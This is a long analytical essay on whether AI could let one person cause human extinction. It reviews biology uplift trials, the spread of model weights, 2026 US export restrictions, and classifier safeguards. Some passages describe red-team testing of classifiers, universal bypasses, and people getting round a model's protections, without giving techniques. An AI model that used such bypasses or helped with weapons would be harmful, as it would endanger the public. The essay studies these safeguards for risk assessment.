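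The warning is better evidence than a thought experiment because the people who gave it knew the subject and abandoned their own research. It also suggests a weakness in the argument from dispersal. Isolation works against a disease that people catch from one another, but an organism that had overrun the natural world might reach communities that had no contact with anyone. Still, if many species died out, humans might not be among them, since they could try to seal themselves off or develop treatments. Leading laboratories have also not managed to make mirror bacteria, so making them is a long way from being cheap and easy. For mirror bacteria to be a recipe for ruin, AI would have to do most of the scientific work and make the physical work simple.

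In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) adds that whether something is a recipe for ruin depends on its surroundings. A germ that devastates one population may not harm another that is already immune. He worries most about what he calls *dominant* recipes, which would be extremely hard to defend against no matter what else people had invented. One example would be an easy way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, though he considers this implausible. He takes more seriously the possibility of self-replicating machines that consume their environment, because he thinks something similar has happened at least twice, when life began and when early organisms filled the air with oxygen.

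Richards and colleagues mention a later case, in which the spread of plants is thought to have helped wipe out three-quarters of all species. Living things can transform the whole planet, but these changes took a very long time, and some life survived them.

Nielsen also isn't always discussing extinction. In his 2025 essay, he says that a death rate of "only" 99 per cent would be small comfort. Most people would agree, but 80 million people would still be alive.

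### What could count as evidence

Nielsen accepts that nobody can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way. Inventing a cheap technology that immediately killed everyone would prove it, but no one would be left to learn from the result. The hypothesis also covers every technology that people could ever develop, far more than anyone could examine.

In the 2024 essay, he describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that make the danger from superintelligence especially hard to demonstrate. If people can describe a route to extinction in detail, finding it didn't take superhuman intelligence. If an argument for the danger is strong enough, people will probably act on it and prevent the outcome. The most convincing argument would be a detailed plan, which responsible people don't want to write or share.

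These paradoxes explain why the lack of a published recipe is weak evidence that none exists. Suppose someone starts with a 50 per cent estimate that a recipe exists, and thinks that if it does, there is a 90 per cent chance nobody would have published it by now. Seeing no published recipe should then lower their estimate only to about 47 per cent. But the paradoxes give no reason to start at 50 per cent. If no recipe existed, none would have been published either, and people could explain the absence in the same way.

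Evidence about particular candidates is easier to get. A candidate becomes more plausible when specialists propose a mechanism and others try to refute it and fail. It becomes less plausible when a calculation shows it can't work, as with the idea that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, or when it needs something that knowledge can't supply. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, once said there was a way to make a bomb so simple that he didn't want to describe it. His remarks prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, probably because the nuclear material is so hard to get.

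Taylor's story also shows why looking for this evidence can be dangerous, since others worked out their own designs even though he gave none. The published research may also look more reassuring than it should, because people who found a recipe for ruin would have good reason to keep quiet, while people who had ruled one out could safely publish.

### Whether "capable enough" assumes the answer

People who believe that AI could cause extinction sometimes answer every practical obstacle by saying that a capable enough AI would find a way around it. Whether this is a good answer depends on what "capable" means.

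If "the means" refers to an AI able to cause extinction, then one person with it could do so by definition, but that doesn't show such an AI can exist. The claim that someone would cause extinction if everyone had the means uses the phrase in this sense, so it isn't evidence that the capability is coming.

Even an extremely intelligent AI might not enable one person to kill all of humanity, because it could find a method only if the laws of nature allow one. Nielsen's definition of superintelligence leaves out tasks that people already do about as well as possible, such as playing noughts and crosses, where even a perfect player can't beat a competent one. Nobody knows whether killing all of humanity is like noughts and crosses in this respect or more like chess, in which computers found ways to win that no human had seen.

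RAND's hypothesis stands until somebody describes a scenario that would conclusively kill everyone, and the people most worried about such scenarios don't want to describe them. A sceptic can't refute Nielsen without ruling out technologies that nobody has imagined. The failure to refute either position is therefore weak evidence that it's right, and a reasonable person could hold almost any view between the two.

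If RAND's nuclear finding is correct, the nine nuclear states couldn't kill everyone even by using all their warheads together. So even if an AI made one person as powerful as all nine, that person still couldn't cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The AI would have to give its user control of industry on a vast scale, lasting control of the world, or a method that no government has ever had.

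## What tests show about AI help for unskilled people

Nobody has tested whether AI could give one person a way to kill everyone, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so safely. Researchers have instead measured whether AI helps untrained people do parts of the work needed to make a biological weapon. They call the improvement *uplift*. In the usual test, one group gets the internet and a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, while a similar group gets only the internet.

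Researchers avoid using real weapons in these tests. Bengio and colleagues explain that a realistic study might break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore often use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, such as growing low-risk bacteria. The results differ sharply depending on whether people have to write an answer or make something work in a laboratory.

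### Written tasks

AI models now outscore specialists on many written tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that 13 models scored between 48 and 61 per cent on questions about practical laboratory work with human pathogens, while human experts scored 31 per cent. But a high score doesn't show what a beginner could do with a model's answers.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments for *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long computer task, either with or without AI.

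Across eight sets of tasks, people with AI were about 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using the internet had also taken four of the tests, and beginners with AI beat them on three. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this comparison somewhat overstates how well the beginners did. The results on the written tests also come from just ten people, although each answered many questions.

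The AI models often did better alone than the beginners did with their help. The beginners either failed to get the best answers out of the AI or didn't recognise them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a similar benefit when people had to write laboratory instructions. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with people who had only the internet. Odds can make a difference sound larger than it is. If 20 per cent of people could write a feasible procedure without AI, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54 per cent could with it, or 2.7 times as many.

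### Laboratory tasks

The largest trial of hands-on work found much less benefit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people from the Boston area with minimal laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

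For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent four hours each weekday in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

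The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did, compared with five in the internet group. The table compares this result with the researchers' assumptions when they planned the trial, and with predictions from biology specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events.

| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
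|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Specialists' and superforecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Everyone had expected AI to more than double the success rate. But so few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out a benefit of that size. The data are consistent with the AI group being anywhere from 0.25 to 2.6 times as likely to succeed as the internet group. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

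Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69 per cent kept a culture of human cells alive and growing, compared with 55 per cent in the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also got further through most of the procedures. Hong and colleagues combined the results for all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent probability that the true figure was between 0.74 and 2.62. The researchers added this analysis after the trial because so few people had completed the tasks, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

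AISI is more positive about AI's help with laboratory work. It reports that beginners in its internal studies succeeded at hard tasks when they had AI, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But it gives no figures, and the heavier users might have done better even without AI. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people who used AI more were not significantly better at growing cells.

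### Why good answers didn't lead to good laboratory work

Part of the explanation is that experts write the questions in most tests, using the right technical terms and including the details that matter. A beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice when the answer is wrong. Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people using AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

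Many people concluded that the beginners lacked *tacit knowledge*, practical know-how that is hard to put into words. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) argue in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that this was only part of the problem. With colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND, they read the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI and found that the AI had often given bad advice.

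One task was to assemble pieces of DNA, which meant choosing the right pieces and a suitable method before starting the hands-on work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right pieces, but many of them had also requested wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate for the hands-on work may have been as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29) instead of 21 per cent (12 of 56).

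Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded 41 per cent of the time, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. But it suggests that better advice alone could have helped substantially more people complete this task.

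Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, call lack of experience a poor defence against biological attacks. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and how to follow a whole procedure in weeks to months. Learning to diagnose unfamiliar experimental failures takes years, but they think the simplest route to causing harm needs only the basic skills.

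The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or AI, far more than the researchers had expected. But only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks in eight weeks. Someone who wanted to kill everyone would also probably need to develop something new, which would take judgement that people need years to acquire.

### What the developers concluded

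AI companies have had to decide how to release their models without waiting for better evidence. Amodei writes that, by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested AI might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in some relevant areas. Hong and colleagues' range for a typical laboratory task includes a doubling but not a tripling, although they and Anthropic measured different tasks.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stronger protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the danger threshold in its policy, but it couldn't rule out that further testing would find some. Bengio and colleagues describe similar decisions at two other companies that year. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as having "High capability" in this area. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an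 early warning under the company's own policy. None of these decisions established that a beginner could build a weapon with the model.

Anthropic's more recent judgements are firmer. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a *known* weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of *new* weapons.

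Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model's tests and risks, treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic called the CB-2 conclusion "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same conclusions about the later Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. CB-2 is the more relevant threshold for extinction, but a model could reach it and still be far from being able to help someone cause extinction, since most new weapons would not threaten everyone.

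These judgements don't necessarily conflict with the laboratory trial, which tested older models on people with less training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that the benefit may depend on what the user already knows, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. In a test of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier 2026 model, Anthropic had biologists with doctorates write plans, some using AI and others using only the internet. The AI group's plans earned 64 per cent of the available marks and the other group's earned 37 per cent, but even the best plans were not fully viable.

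### Why the results go out of date

OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 before the eight-week laboratory trial had finished. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended, and companies have released much more capable models since then. Earlier trials, most of which found little or no benefit, went out of date in the same way. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced AI could do.

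The kind of help AI gives is also changing. Participants in the trial used AI as an adviser and did all the physical work themselves. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the equipment. Someone using a laboratory like this would need much less practical skill.

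Turner points out that skilled people still built AutoDNA, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some of its breakdowns. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells, and its developers didn't test whether a beginner could use it for dangerous work. But if such laboratories became common and took requests from anyone, we would learn much less about what beginners could achieve by testing how well they handle equipment.

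### From a laboratory task to human extinction

No trial has measured whether AI could help someone cause human extinction, only whether it helps with a small part of something far less harmful. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants didn't have to find materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. Completing every task perfectly would have shown that a participant could make a harmless virus in a laboratory somebody else had equipped, but not that they could make a dangerous one, let alone one that could reach every isolated community on Earth.

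Forecasters expect AI to increase the risk of an outbreak much less than it increases beginners' success in the laboratory. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as high if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful. Nearly all such outbreaks would fall far short of killing everyone.

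Uplift is also a ratio, so its importance depends on how likely a person is to cause extinction without AI. Suppose each of eight billion people has a one in a trillion chance per year of causing extinction. The chance of extinction within ten years is then about 8 per cent, and if AI tripled each person's chance, it would rise to about 21 per cent. If no method of killing everyone existed, tripling each person's chance would leave it at zero. Researchers have estimated the ratio in trials of a few laboratory tasks, but nobody has measured the chance of causing extinction without AI.

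A trial in which AI gave little help doesn't refute the claim that someone would cause extinction, because that claim assumes people have an AI capable of it. The trials are better evidence of how close current AI is to giving people that ability, though they cover only a few of the steps.

These tests also measure how much AI helps a typical volunteer, but one exceptional person might be enough to cause extinction. Hong and colleagues paid their participants by the hour, and 25 of the 153 still left early or missed too many sessions. A rare attacker might be far more persistent. A trial of this size would probably miss anyone so unusual. If AI enabled only one beginner in 1,000 to do something dangerous, a group of 77 would have about a 7 per cent chance of including even one such person.

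## The case that the capability need not reach everyone

When an AI model is first trained, only its developer has it. If a model could be used to cause human extinction, other people would get that capability only if the developer sold access to the model or published it, if someone stole it, or if someone else built another. Some people think that governments and companies can block these routes, and therefore that the capability need not reach everyone.

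This reply is about N, the number of people with access. If each person with the means had a one in ten billion chance per year of causing extinction, it would be almost certain within ten years if eight billion people had the means. If only 10,000 people had access, the risk over a century would be about 0.01 per cent. Those people might be less likely than average to cause extinction, because employers could vet them, or more likely, because people who seek that kind of power may be unusual in other ways. But they would have to be enormously more likely to do it to cancel out their smaller number.

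### Why it could stay in few hands

Training the strongest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, write that the cost of staying at the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. They add that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the leading systems. Private individuals and most governments could not train one of these models today.

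All this spending produces a very large file of the model's trained parameters, or *weights*. A developer can keep that file on its own servers and let customers send questions to the model. It can then ban a user, add safeguards or withdraw the model.

Developers choose whether to publish a model's weights, and some have changed their minds. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in 2023, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists Meta's 2026 model Muse Spark as available only through an interface that Meta controls. Alibaba has published the weights of some Qwen models but not others. A developer can also release a model in stages, starting with a small group of vetted users, and stop if something goes wrong.

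### The comparison with uranium

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make the fullest argument for restricting access in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect powerful states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. Terrorists are less predictable than states, so Hendrycks and his coauthors want to limit what terrorists can do instead of trying to influence what terrorists want. They credit export controls on nuclear material, chemical ingredients and biological agents with helping to keep catastrophes from such weapons rare.

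One proposal is to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence naming the chips and the buyer, the buyer would have to report any resale, and inspectors would check that the chips were where they should be. Chips would be easier to control than uranium in some ways, because manufacturers could make them report roughly where they are, or stop working unless they regularly received permission to continue.

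Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to guard their model weights against terrorist groups and against employees who might leak them on principle. They consider it implausible that companies could keep out the most capable states. They write that a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or the messaging program Slack is enough to spy on most AI companies. Making the companies secure against a superpower could take years and would drive away many of their foreign researchers.

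This concession is smaller than it may seem, because if a foreign government stole an extinction-capable AI, the world would be more dangerous but the AI would still not be widely available. Anyone who published it would make it so, which is why they call for an international agreement never to release the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist. They think rival states could agree on this out of self-interest, much as the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed.

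Controls have kept nuclear weapons from individuals much better than from states, which is encouraging, but AI lacks some of the features that made this possible. Stolen uranium can't be copied, whereas someone who steals a model's weights can give copies to everyone, and nobody can get them back. The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance also falls every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little. And chip controls do less to stop people from using existing models than from training new ones, because using a model takes far fewer chips.

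Far more businesses have a legitimate use for AI than for highly enriched uranium, so AI inspectors would also have to find a few dangerous uses among a vast number of ordinary ones.

### How capabilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why training costs fall. The computing power that a dollar buys has doubled about every two years for the chips used in AI. Better algorithms also halved the computing power needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together these two trends would cut the cost of a given result about 3.6-fold a year. Costs fell at close to that rate for one standard image-recognition task, where training a model cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

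GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. If costs kept falling 3.6-fold a year, training a similar model would cost about $1 million after three and a half years and about $1,000 after nine. This is only an illustration, because language models may not follow the trend for image recognition, but it shows how an individual might be able to afford in about a decade what only a giant company can afford now.

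Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling costs. The *access effect* is that more people can afford any given level of performance. The *performance effect* is that the same money buys better performance, which also benefits the biggest spenders. Large developers therefore tend to reach a new capability first, followed by smaller companies and then individuals. By the time individuals have it, the large developers have something better. Their lead may help with defence, but it doesn't stop the older capability from spreading. If that capability was enough to kill everyone, it wouldn't matter that a few companies had a better one.

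Large developers may not always be the first to build a dangerous capability. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues warn that specialised biological tools like this could help someone develop a weapon, and controls on the largest collections of chips would not cover these tools.

Most people will never need to train a model themselves, because there are quicker ways to get one.

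- **Smaller models catch up with older, larger ones.** In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored about the same on Epoch AI's index of general capability as Grok 4, released by xAI the previous July. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, Moonshot used less than a fiftieth of the computing power.
- **Developers copy from each other's models.** They can put many questions to a strong model and train a weaker one on its answers, which is called *distillation*. The original developer can try to detect and block this, but it can't sell answers without revealing some of what its model knows.
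- **Thieves take the weights.** A competitor, a government or a major terrorist group might break in, or an employee might copy the file.
- **Developers publish the weights.** This is the fastest route, and it takes only one developer.

A leak that is unlikely at any one organisation in a given year becomes likely across several organisations and years, for the same reason that a rare attacker is likely to turn up in a large population. If five organisations each had an extinction-capable model and a 2 per cent chance per year of losing or publishing it, the chance that at least one did so within ten years would be about 64 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that it gets harder to keep the weights of such models secure as more organisations hold them.

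### How far behind the open models are

Researchers have measured how long open-weight models take to match the best closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several of these measurements. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports another, by the UK's AISI.

| Capability | Source | Published | Lag |
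|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber | AISI, in Semafor | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Visual reasoning about assembling furniture | Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The true lag may be somewhat longer, because developers can train their models on public test questions, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

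Measuring the lag in months can also hide how much less capable open models still are. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated in June that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used, and the best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Nobody could yet say how long open models would take to reach 60.

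A British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, found a similar mixture. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 broke all the way through a simulated company network in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. On a separate set of 41 tasks, the best closed models achieved the most serious kind of break-in about 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did. The assessors had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less out of those models than the assessors did.

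None of these comparisons measured help with biological weapons, let alone with killing everyone. Releasing a model's weights also doesn't necessarily put it within everyone's reach. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so most people would have to rent machines to run it. But smaller models catch up quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

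### Which capabilities reach cheap models

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether cheap models catch up on a capability depends on whether that capability has a ceiling. Today's lag of a few months therefore doesn't show that they will catch up on everything.

They compare a developer on a fixed budget with one that spends more every year. Better chips and algorithms multiply the effective computing power of the first by some factor *a* each year. The second gets the same improvements and also buys more chips, so its computing power grows by a larger factor, *b*. If both start with computing power C, and P is the performance that a given amount of computing power produces, the gap between them after t years is

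P(b^t C) − P(a^t C).

If performance has a ceiling, this gap between richer and poorer developers eventually shrinks to nothing, because the richer ones run out of room to improve while the poorer ones keep approaching the same limit. If there is no ceiling, the gap usually lasts. The exceptions are performance measures that grow very slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power.

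Chess illustrates both cases. Engines may keep getting stronger with more computing power for a very long time, so the best may always beat those that run on less. But someone who only wants to beat the human world champion needs only an engine running on a budget smartphone.

Many dangerous capabilities resemble beating the world champion, because a better model may add little once one model has succeeded. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of guiding a beginner through important steps in making a weapon. Such an ability will eventually reach developers with small budgets, so limits on a rival's chips would "function as a delay rather than a permanent ceiling".

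The delay between the leader and small developers could still be long. Suppose a dangerous capability takes a million times today's computing power, and that the leader's effective computing power grows tenfold a year while a small developer's grows threefold. The leader reaches the capability in six years and the small developer in about 12.6. If it took only a thousand times today's computing power, the leader would need three years and the small developer about 6.3. The delay is longer for harder capabilities, which is mildly reassuring because killing everyone is presumably very hard.

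Whether extinction works like this depends on how it could happen. If there is a recipe for ruin that no defence can stop, an attacker only needs to learn it, and cheap models should eventually be able to help. The recipe might spread even sooner, since somebody could write it down. If an attacker instead has to outwit defenders, success depends on how good the attacker's AI is compared with theirs, and matching the best models of a few years earlier may not be enough. Fogelson and colleagues say that adapting to active defenders may be one of the abilities where a lead still matters.

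The result also concerns the long run. The leaders may pull further ahead before anyone catches up, and they will stay ahead longer if they keep their best algorithms secret. But as long as some improvements continue to reach everyone, secrecy delays the outcome and doesn't change it.

### Restriction in 2026

In 2026 the United States government tried to control who could use some of the most capable models. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told national security agencies to create a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. According to Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, developers could then choose to ask whether an unreleased model was capable enough to qualify for review. The government would get access to qualifying models up to 30 days before release. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right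 Map for AI Oversight* notes that the order expressly authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

Ten days later the government came much closer to licensing. Anthropic had just released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and officials had reportedly found ways around their safeguards, according to Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the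 weaknesses.

*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* (Addington, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to add safeguards, and that Fable 5 returned to public use on 1 July. While the controls were in place, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

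Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that the government still hadn't published the framework in October, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. People with quite different politics made the same complaint. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the order is in practice an involuntary approval system, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but objects that this government acted arbitrarily and after the fact.

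The withdrawal showed that a government can remove a model worldwide almost at once, provided that a company it controls still holds the weights. It is weaker evidence about whether a restriction can last, because this one ended after 19 days. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, thinks the reversal showed that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. That may be right, but the government had also obtained the extra safeguards, so it could equally have lifted the restriction because the order had achieved its purpose.

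Two weeks after Fable 5 came back, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights before the end of July. The Commerce Department couldn't switch off a Chinese model running on other people's computers. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks after a developer publishes a model, but only if governments apply them at the right points.

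### The argument against keeping AI in few hands

Restricting AI gives power to whoever keeps access to it. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, an article for the AI research group fast.ai, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue that the greatest risks from technology have come from people who controlled it and used it to gain wealth and power. They were responding to a public statement about extinction signed by the heads of AI companies, among others. They thought these executives were the best placed to abuse AI, and that the regulations the executives proposed would strengthen their position.

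Lazar and colleagues expect that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do any harm a rogue AI might do, but much earlier, and would be far more likely to do it. They doubt that extinction deserves more attention than the harm AI already does, and they don't trust the industry to decide who is safe.

Openness also has practical benefits. Semafor notes that users can adapt an open-weight model to their own needs and collaborate on it more easily, and outside researchers can look for faults that its developer missed. It offers most countries independence as well. When Anthropic switched off its models in June after an order meant to restrict a dangerous capability, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The order therefore gave other countries a reason to want models that nobody can restrict, and Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one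 way to prepare for another shutdown.

These arguments are strong for publishing most of today's models but much weaker for publishing one that could cause human extinction. If only one company or government had such an AI, it might oppress everyone else for generations, but people could survive that and perhaps end it. If everyone had it, humanity would survive only if each of billions of people either never tried to cause extinction or tried and failed.

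People who worry about concentrated power don't have to support universal access. Lazar and colleagues ask whether there is "a democratic majority for creating such systems at all". If nobody built an AI capable of causing human extinction, neither the public nor the AI companies would have one.

### Whether restriction prevents access or only delays it

Advocates of restriction mostly claim that it buys time. Hendrycks and colleagues call non-proliferation "not a permanent solution" and want governments to use the time to make society harder to attack. Pilz and colleagues think full control over the spread of dangerous models may remain unachievable even with global coordination and strict oversight of chips.

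The time could be much longer than the table of lags suggests. Open models are only a few months behind partly because several capable developers choose to publish their work. If governments persuaded or forced all of them to stop, and nobody stole their work, everyone else would have to wait until training became cheap enough. If training costs fell as fast as they did for image recognition, someone with $1,000 would wait about nine years to train a model that originally cost $100 million, and longer for one that cost billions. But the wait could end at any time if anyone published such a model.

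If wide availability would bring an annual extinction rate of 0.08, keeping the capability in a few hands for ten years would avoid a 55 per cent chance of extinction during that decade. But the same risk would begin afterwards if nothing else had changed.

To make the delay permanent, governments would have to control smaller and smaller amounts of computing power as costs fell, and eventually people's home computers. They might do better to control the other things an attacker would need. Pilz and colleagues suggest restricting laboratory equipment and checking orders for synthetic DNA, so that people who knew how to make a dangerous pathogen still couldn't make one. This would work as long as every route to extinction needed something that governments could recognise and control.

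## Whether a system open to all can refuse the dangerous request

A developer can let everyone use a model and still withhold its most dangerous capabilities. If developers did this reliably for every public AI that could be used to cause human extinction, the capability to cause extinction would not be widely available.

Anthropic already offers one underlying model in two versions. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, but only users Anthropic has approved can use Claude Mythos 5, which has some of the safeguards lifted.

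### How companies withhold a capability

The simplest method is to train the model to refuse. Amodei writes that Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Training the model this way adds almost nothing to the cost of each answer, but it relies on the model's judgement, which a user can try to influence.

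Some companies therefore add *classifiers*, separate AI systems that check conversations and block dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a design with two stages. The first stage screens every conversation, using very little computing power because it reuses calculations the main model is already doing. It passes anything suspicious to a second classifier, which uses more computing power, reads the question and answer together, and decides whether to block them. The first stage can be oversuspicious because a false alarm there uses a little extra computing power and doesn't bother the user.

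The table gives results from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. A universal bypass is a method that works on most dangerous questions in a field.

| | First version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Universal bypasses found in testing | 1 | None |

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the newer version and found one serious weakness. Amodei puts the cost of classifiers at close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models.

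People have still got round protections like these, including Fable 5's. Anthropic then added a classifier that blocks the technique used on Fable 5 in over 99 per cent of cases, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

Amodei argues that extracting a single forbidden fact doesn't really defeat the classifiers, because they are meant to stop a model from guiding someone through obscure steps for weeks or months. That is reasonable if the AI is an adviser on a long project, but it would be much less reassuring if a recipe for ruin existed and fit in one answer.

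In the earlier invented example, 80 people a year try to cause extinction and an average of 0.8 succeed. If safeguards stopped 95 per cent of those people, that average would fall to 0.04, and the chance of extinction within ten years would fall from over 99.9 per cent to about 33 per cent. To get that chance below 1 per cent, safeguards would have to stop almost 99.9 per cent of them.

### The cost to everyone else

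Developers can make a classifier stricter, but it will then block more harmless requests. Anthropic calls the extra strictness a "safety margin" and gave Fable 5 a larger one than its earlier models. At launch, Fable 5 passed most questions about biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model. Anthropic said it would otherwise have had to delay the release by weeks or months to refine the classifier. The rerouting affected fewer than 5 per cent of all sessions, but a large share of those must have come from biologists.

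In August the company rewrote the classifier's rules and cut these diversions by about 85 per cent. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company still withholds help with subjects such as virology and toxicology, where useful and dangerous work overlap.

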